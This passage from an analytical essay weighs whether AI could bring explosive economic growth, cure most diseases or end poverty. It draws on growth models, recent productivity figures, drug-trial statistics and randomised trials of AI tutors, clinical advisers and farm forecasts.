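| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative, growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral, no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could move either way |
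| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, but more than a century away | One measure strong, two mild |
| Rapid productivity growth missing from the statistics | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus used 80% as the threshold for capital's share because growth in his simulation passed 20% a year at about that point. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

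Of the lab's twelve indicators, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". Its method is also biased toward finding a transformation. It compares recent data with what would have been likely if each indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, so an old trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before AI could write a useful program.

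### The tasks that stay hard

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose bottleneck example Thorstad borrowed, explain how an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of their argument, if AI could automate research, growth might rise or even become infinite under certain conditions. But if some essential tasks are hard to improve, those tasks determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

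Suppose that making a product takes ten hours, of which AI can speed up eight. The other two hours always need a person.

| Speed of the automated work | Hours per product | Output per hour, compared with the start | Share of time spent on the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 | 4.8 | 96% |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.008 | 5.0 | 99.6% |

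If each tenfold gain took three years, output per hour would grow by about 53% a year during the first gain, 10% during the second and barely 1% during the third. Growth would slow even though the AI kept improving at the same rate, because almost all the remaining working time would go on tasks it couldn't do. The same effect helps to explain why decades of automation have not sharply raised growth. Nordhaus found a mild version of it in American consumer spending. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth in consumption by roughly 0.1% a year.

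In the example, growth is explosive for three years before it slows, and an economy three and a half times as productive would be very different from today's. The example also assumes that the two hard hours stay hard. If AI learned to do one of them almost instantly, output would double again. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it suggests looking less at AI's strengths and more at how quickly it masters the work it does worst.

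### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu reached his low figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by taking the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist with within ten years and multiplying it by the average cost saving per task. He began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that using AI would be worth the cost for only 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

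The calculation is useful because anyone can change the inputs, and some are out of date. The experiments tested early chatbots helping with short tasks, but AI agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week. If AI affected all of the 20% and halved their cost, productivity would rise by 10% over the decade, or about one percentage point a year. That would be a historic boom, but far below 30% a year.

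Acemoglu's method doesn't produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs, because it counts savings on existing tasks once and leaves out the feedback that would cause such growth, in which output is spent on more AI workers and AI speeds up invention. Acemoglu didn't expect AI to transform science within ten years. His estimate is therefore a reasonable forecast if AI remains a tool, but it isn't evidence that AI will remain a tool.

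### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the singularity thesis and the hope of a swift end to disease and poverty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Invention can be very fast while the later stages take decades.

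Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electricity and retrained their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. Many people can also use a technology for only a small part of their work. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most a few per cent of working hours.

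Their newer evidence is mixed. The shadow evaluations they worked on in 2026 support their doubts about automated research, since the agents' papers received clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering themselves, so tool development seems to be faster than a comparison with electricity would suggest, at least in software.

80,000 Hours gives a good reason to expect faster diffusion this time. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors, but a capable digital worker could take over an existing job and use the same software, email and instructions as the person before it. Something like this has already happened inside Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the new code. Programming may be the easiest case, though, because programmers can test the output at once and often enjoy trying new tools, advantages that hospitals lack.

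Diffusion also matters less to the singularity thesis than to the optimists' case. An AI company can use its own models to build better ones even if the rest of the economy doesn't change. Slow adoption by hospitals and governments would delay cures and growth in poor countries, but it wouldn't stop AI companies from improving their models this way. To counter that possibility, Narayanan and Kapoor need their other argument, that AI will keep struggling with open-ended research.

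### What the latest figures show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But such jumps are common. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the next and 0.2% at the end of that year. Brown attributes part of the latest growth to the construction of AI facilities and investment in software. Building a data centre adds to output even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

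Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better test. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) later revised to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore returned to its long-run average, but this may owe little to AI. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), says the gains so far predate AI. In manufacturing, where a loop of robots building robots would have to appear, productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

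Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers. In nonfarm businesses, their share was 52.7%, the lowest since 1947. This fits Nordhaus's third test. It fits the weak-link argument less well, because workers' share should be growing if human work is already the bottleneck. But the decline began long before modern AI, and economists disagree about its causes. Even starting from 47.3%, capital's share would not reach Nordhaus's 80% until the mid-2090s at the rate he projected.

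None of this can settle the dispute yet. Acemoglu's effect of less than 0.1 points a year would be too small to see in figures that officials revise by more than a point within weeks. The explosive-growth models predict little until AI can replace most workers, so they also fit with ordinary growth today. Interest rates might give an earlier sign, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which lets lenders charge higher rates. The Stanford lab found that real interest rates were somewhat high in July, but not decisively outside their usual range.

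The next few years should be more informative. To climb steadily from about 2.5% a year now to 30% by the end of 2035, growth would have to double every two and a half years, reaching 5% by the middle of 2029 and 10% by the end of 2031. Sustained growth of 5% would be very hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. If growth stayed near 2.5%, a steady rise to 30% by the mid-2030s would be much less likely, but a sudden jump could still follow if AI became able to replace most workers all at once.

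## Whether AI could end most disease

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the most detailed case that AI could find cures for most diseases, and prove that they work, within a few years. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran Anthropic, assumes that an AI this capable is coming and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

### A century of biology in ten years

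The "powerful AI" Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff which experiments to run. It works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and its developer can run millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

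He rejects the idea that such a system would add very little because data and social obstacles already set the pace of research. He also rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity". The singularity thesis allows about a decade, so he is dismissing only an extreme version of it. In a footnote, he says powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because other things would soon limit scientific progress. He lists five:

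- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
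- **The laws of physics.**

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal studies.

He still expects progress in biology to become about ten times faster. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field, and most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that success depends on skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

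CRISPR is a good example of a useful idea that went unnoticed for years, and millions of AI systems reading the literature might find others. But it then took about 11 years to get from the published editing technique, in 2012, to the first approved treatment based on it, in late 2023. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude has found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. Amodei predicted this kind of discovery, but it is at the very start of the same process of developing a treatment.

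### What he predicts for each disease

Amodei's central forecast is that biologists would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He says the details will almost certainly be wrong.

| Condition | Prediction | His caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Ending it everywhere also depends on poverty |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Some rare cancers may persist |
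| Genetic disease | Screening prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most of the rest | Conditions that affect cells all over the body may last longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes and most other illnesses | Better treatment | He thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
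| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm this within ten years |

He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.

Amodei's cancer forecast goes further than the trend he bases it on, a decades-long fall in death rates of about 2% a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. His forecast for ageing has even less support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges. We can learn little from that about how to keep a 100-year-old alive for another 50 years.

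### Later forecasts by Amodei and Hassabis

In September 2026, Amodei said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Two months later, in a video for potential Anthropic investors, he gave a deadline of less than ten years for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "relics of the past" and reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called the timeline impossible.

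EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the timeline in the 2024 essay starts only once powerful AI exists. If that happened in 2028, the essay's window would run from 2033 to 2038, and part of it would fall after the new deadline. The essay also set more modest goals for some of these diseases, such as preventing Alzheimer's without necessarily reversing it.

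Demis Hassabis's forecasts, by contrast, have become longer-term and vaguer. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and runs the drug design company Isomorphic Labs. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, an interview from April 2025, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He also thought AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he predicted that AI would revolutionise health in 10 to 15 years. He hoped that some of Isomorphic's cancer drugs would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, its first drugs were still moving towards trials.

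### Where the years go

Drug developers begin with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then test the best candidates in cells and animals. If a candidate seems safe enough, they test it in people in three phases and apply to a regulator for approval.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes figures for the three phases from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* compares the search for a molecule in the company's own AI-assisted projects with the industry average.

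| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | Time saved by AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | – | Down to 13 months on average at Insilico |
| Animal studies | Months or more | – | No clear evidence |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | No clear evidence |
| Phase 2: signs that the drug works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear evidence |
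| Phase 3: comparison with a placebo or another treatment, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | No clear evidence |
| Approval | Often about a year | – | No clear evidence |

Together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 succeed in phase 3. Cancer drugs do worse. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, fewer than 5% pass all three phases, and their trials take 10.8 years on average.

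In *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), Hassabis said that searching for the right molecule "takes all the time", with trials as a final check. But in the table, trials usually take at least as long as the search.

Suppose discovery takes five years, and trials and approval take another seven. If AI cut discovery to one year, the total would fall by a third, from twelve years to eight. Even if discovery were instant, trials and approval would still take seven years.

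| Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Attempts, one after another, that fit into ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 0 |
| 1 year | 7 years | 8 years | 1 |
| Instant | 7 years | 7 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 5 |

Long trials would delay new drugs without necessarily reducing their number. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates each year, and there were enough patients to test them all, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach the market each year. This is why Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

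The last column is a bigger problem for him, because he expects that finding a cure will often take "a few tries". If each try took eight years, only those begun in the first two years could finish within ten, which would leave no time to complete a second try that learned from the first. His forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. As a rule of thumb, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been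 enough. He expects development to take about a year for drugs that work this well, and hopes that better cell and animal experiments, or simulations, will let researchers run fewer trials.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients and follow them over time, no matter how good the drug is. The cost can deter companies even when the science is sound. Osteoporosis has good animal models, for example, but its trials need so many patients that companies hesitate to invest. AI also needs human data to learn which drugs will work, and much of that has to come from early trials. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports similar doubts among drug company executives and medical experts.

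Both sides have a point, but about different diseases. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers soon caught it. A trial of a very effective drug for advanced cancer might also give a clear result within months, because untreated tumours grow quickly. But a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's can't show that it works until some of the people not taking it fall ill, which may take many years. Researchers could save much of that time with a blood test or scan that reliably predicted the disease, but they would first have to follow people for years to show that it did.

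### Do AI-designed drugs work more often?

The argument for shorter trials assumes that AI will design drugs that work much better than today's. The best-known evidence comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who followed 75 drugs that AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results (about 87%) succeeded. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

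*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. But the phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. Andreas Bender and others note that most of these companies chose well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies themselves, which used the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

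The phase 2 sample is too small to show whether AI helps. Four of the ten drugs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. AI might be making no difference, or it might have doubled the chance of success.

Improvement in phase 2 would matter far more than improvement in phase 1. At the FDA's rates, developers need to start about 16 drugs in phase 1 for one to succeed in phase 3. Raising the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 87% would reduce that to about 13. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would reduce it to 8.

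Several AI-assisted drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, which its developers dropped after phase 1 even though it seemed safe. Most drugs fail, so we can't conclude much about AI from a few failures, but they show that quick early progress doesn't guarantee a treatment.

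### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI's ability to find new biology, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. BiopharmaTrend describes a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients at 22 sites in China received either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Side effects were about as common in every group, according to the medical news site AJMC.

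This result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life. Rentosertib also shows how long human trials can take, even when the earlier work is fast. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the work before human trials at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. The drug entered phase 1 in 2021, but the phase 2a results didn't appear in a journal until 2025, and it still needs larger trials.

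Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* (Beaney, 2025) reports that it met all its goals in two randomised phase 3 trials. The trials had 693 and 1,108 patients, according to Léa's summary of data presented at a 2026 conference. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 5% to 10% on a placebo. About 30% had completely clear skin (AJMC, 2025). In June, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026) reported that the drug had completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in another trial, over 2.5 times the share on a rival pill. The FDA should decide early in 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib. As of October 2026, the agency had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

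These are excellent results for patients but weaker evidence for Amodei's argument. Dermatology Times notes that the rival pill, Sotyktu, acts on the same protein. Zasocitinib is therefore a better molecule for a target researchers already understood. AI's share of the credit is also in dispute. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

### AI in breast cancer screening

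The largest medical trial of AI tested software for reading mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women whose scans were randomly assigned to either radiologists using AI or the usual two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

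This is the strongest evidence that AI already improves medical care, since the trial was large, randomised and in ordinary use. It doesn't show that fewer women died. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a better test is how many cancers appeared between screenings. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial began in 2021 and took almost five years to produce these results, partly because researchers still had to wait two years after each scan to see which cancers it had missed, even though the software could read a scan almost at once.

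### What a tenfold speed-up would look like

So far, AI has sped up the early stages of drug development by shortening the search for molecules, and it has helped radiologists find more cancers. Fortune (2026) reports that leading laboratories also use AI agents for analysis and coordination that can otherwise make projects take years. This evidence doesn't show that AI can compress decades of medical progress into a single decade, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast either, because most of these results came from systems far weaker than the "powerful AI" he describes.

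The first sign of such compression would probably come from phase 2 trials. If 40 of the next 50 AI-designed drugs succeeded, including many with new targets, that would show AI had become much better at predicting what helps patients. The next sign would be several drugs for common chronic diseases going from first human trial to approval in two or three years.

Death rates would change last, but they would be the most convincing evidence. If ten years of progress against cancer happened every year, cancer deaths would fall by about 18% a year instead of 2%.

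## Whether AI could end poverty

Dario Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure disease. He argues that invention depends heavily on intelligence, whereas an economy is very complex and also depends on what people are willing to do. Corruption adds to the difficulty because it deepens poverty, which leads to more corruption. His essay describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but he presents this as a goal to work towards and says it won't happen by default.

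A more modest version of the optimists' claim is that AI could provide cheap expertise where doctors, teachers and advisers are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Researchers have begun to test this more modest claim, which nobody can yet do for the dream scenario.

### What 20% growth would mean

An economy that grows by 20% a year becomes 6.2 times as large in ten years. Amodei puts output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, so an increase of that size would raise it to about $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote. He gives a range of five to ten years, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000. His growth rate is also for whole economies, and the region's population grows by roughly 2.5% a year. With that population growth, output per person would reach about $9,700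 in ten years and match China's in about twelve.

Amodei adds that the same growth would raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level of about $75,000 per person. To reach that level in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000. China starts at about that much, but India starts below $3,000.

Amodei's precedent is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, close to the fastest growth any large country has sustained. At that rate an economy becomes 2.6 times as large in ten years, and takes 19 years to grow as much as it would in ten at 20%. Amodei gets to 20% by adding two sources of growth. He thinks AI would help governments make better economic decisions, which might bring growth up to the East Asian rate, and that the spread of new technology would add another 10%. But East Asia's 10% already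 included a great deal of technology from richer countries, so he may be counting some of the same growth twice. Still, AI might produce technologies far better than any East Asia could adopt, so past growth rates don't set a firm limit.

Even half the hoped-for growth would transform the lives of the poorest. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day. If all incomes rose in proportion, a decade of 20% growth would lift everyone who now lives on more than about 60 cents a day over that line, and hardly anyone lives on less. A decade of 10% growth would lift everyone who now lives on more than about $1.50.

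Recent progress has been much slower. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, or one in ten, are extremely poor, and that share hasn't changed since 2019. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor. At the growth rates of the past decade, the number will be higher in 2030 than it is now.

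### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

The most encouraging trial took place in maths lessons in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 classes (1,763 students) at 12 schools to ordinary lessons or lessons with Google's AI tutor. Classes with the tutor were meant to use it in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion.

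The tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because students there usually learn little in a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate.

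Students who were already good at maths gained most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who started one below gained about 0.06. It suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some students back.

An independent company wrote and scored the tests, which makes the result more credible. But the trial can't isolate the AI's effect. The classes with the tutor also had shared devices and structured work in pairs, and every school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A government that bought only the software might get a much smaller benefit.

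### An AI adviser for clinicians in Kenya

Two studies of the same kind of tool in Nairobi gave different impressions because one counted clinicians' errors and the other tracked patients' outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Its software, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* summarises the first study, which Penda and OpenAI published in July 2025. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) calculates that this would prevent errors in tens of thousands of visits a year at Penda alone.

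Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 13 fewer to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

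Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because the AI cost only $0.04 per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost $8, not counting computers, software and training. Clinicians with the tool also wrote better notes and treatment plans, and their patients spent slightly less on antibiotics.

Better advice might not have helped much, because clinicians often ignored the advice they got. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The tool ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits. A newer model in a worse clinic might do more good, though clinicians would still have to act on its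 advice.

### Business advice that helped the strong

People can also follow advice too readily. In a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to an assistant built on GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But it made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

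The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they chose to carry out. A more capable AI might learn enough about each business to steer its owner away from unsuitable ideas, but owners with good judgement are already better placed to use it. Together with the Sierra Leone results, this is a reason to doubt that cheap expertise will automatically narrow the gap between people who are doing well and people who aren't.

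### Farm forecasts and cash

AI has reached far more poor people through weather forecasts than through any of these trials. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly predictions of when continuous monsoon rain would begin in their area. A farmer who plants before a dry spell may lose the crop. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecast combined two AI weather models with past rainfall records. A week ahead, it was about 15% more accurate than what a farmer could infer from past seasons and from whether the rain had started. It also predicted the unusual dry period that year. At longer range, forecasts from the AI models alone weren't good enough to send out.

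Nobody can tell from one season's profits whether such forecasts help. A farmer warned of a possible drought might sensibly buy hardy seeds that yield less, then earn less than the neighbours if the drought never comes. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions. That works if the forecast is reliable and farmers understand it, but the Kenyan business trial shows that people can also change their decisions for the worse. An earlier experiment in the Indian state of Telangana provides some direct evidence of benefit. According to the University of Chicago, month-ahead forecasts there brought farmers substantial savings and prevented losses.

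Researchers are now testing AI farm advice more directly. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial of the chatbot Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial will measure yields and household income. A similar trial in Ethiopia runs until January 2028.

Cash is a useful standard of comparison because it has a much longer record. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes offering a ChatGPT-based adviser on WhatsApp to people in rural Rwanda who had received about $1,000 each. Over six months, 832 people used it, asking about livestock and distant markets but also about sick children and quarrels with a spouse. This tested whether people could and would use the chatbot, and its effect on their incomes is not yet known. GiveDirectly plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it won't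 expand the service unless people's lives measurably improve. Cash alone sets a high standard, since early results from Kenya show recipients spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later.

### What advice cannot supply

The World Bank is almost as ambitious as Amodei. It said in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. These are demanding conditions, since more than half a billion people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity and poor countries have been trying to strengthen their institutions for generations.

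Countries don't need to build their own giant models, but the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that importing AI tools isn't enough, because the tools must suit local languages and institutions. GiveDirectly found that AI performed inconsistently in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. Voice messages, which people who can't read well rely on, were often slow or unreliable, and the models had much more information about the capital than about villages. Patchy internet, expensive data and poor phones also made the tools harder to use. Better models could probably solve the language problem within a few years, but someone would still have to pay for phones and power lines.

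Advice is also less useful to people who can't afford to act on it. A chatbot can recommend a better seed, but that doesn't help a farmer who has no money to buy it and no land of her own to plant it on. The World Bank finds that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own ability to work. That is a good reason to test giving people cash and advice together.

Corruption and war may be the hardest obstacles. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers" who match or beat East Asia's planners, but better advice may not sway a minister who knows a policy is bad and profits from it. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of extremely poor people will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict or weak government, or both. AI can still help deliver relief there, though relief doesn't end the fighting. GiveDirectly reports that an AI-enabled programme in the Democratic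 Republic of Congo paid some families within six days after they were driven from their homes.

### If factories no longer need cheap workers

Poor countries have grown rich partly by making goods for richer ones. Low wages attracted factories, and factory work paid better than farming. AI might close this route before the poorest countries can take it. If robots could sew shirts in Europe as cheaply as people sew them in Ethiopia, companies would have less reason to build factories in Ethiopia. Amodei accepts that automation is a particular challenge for countries that haven't yet industrialised, and leaves the solution to economists and policymakers.

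The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, less than a third of the share in rich countries. This is reassuring for people who already have jobs. But the figure is probably low partly because so many people in poor countries work on farms or in tiny businesses, and it leaves out the factory and office jobs these countries would otherwise have gained later.

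Most poor adults already work. Their employment rate is only six percentage points below that of other adults, but they earn far less. The World Bank estimates that raising their pay to the level of similar workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half, while getting more of them into work would cut extreme poverty by only a fifth. AI that helped a farmer grow more would therefore address the low earnings that keep her poor, but AI that made her labour unnecessary could deepen poverty.

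### Enough wealth, and who would get it

AI could almost certainly create enough wealth to end extreme poverty, because little is needed. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries to estimate the cost of cutting the poverty rate to 1% with cash payments. The worldwide cost would be about 0.3% of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year. Even Acemoglu's very cautious estimate of AI's effect, a gain of 0.66% over a decade, would cover that cost twice if the whole world achieved it.

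The best argument on the other side is that $3 a day is a very low poverty line. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, lives on less than $8.30 a day, and most of them could fall back into extreme poverty after one bad harvest or illness. Payments would also have to continue every year. For these people to have lasting security, their own economies would have to grow, as economies did in East and South Asia. Those regions account for most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990, when it affected 2.3 billion people.

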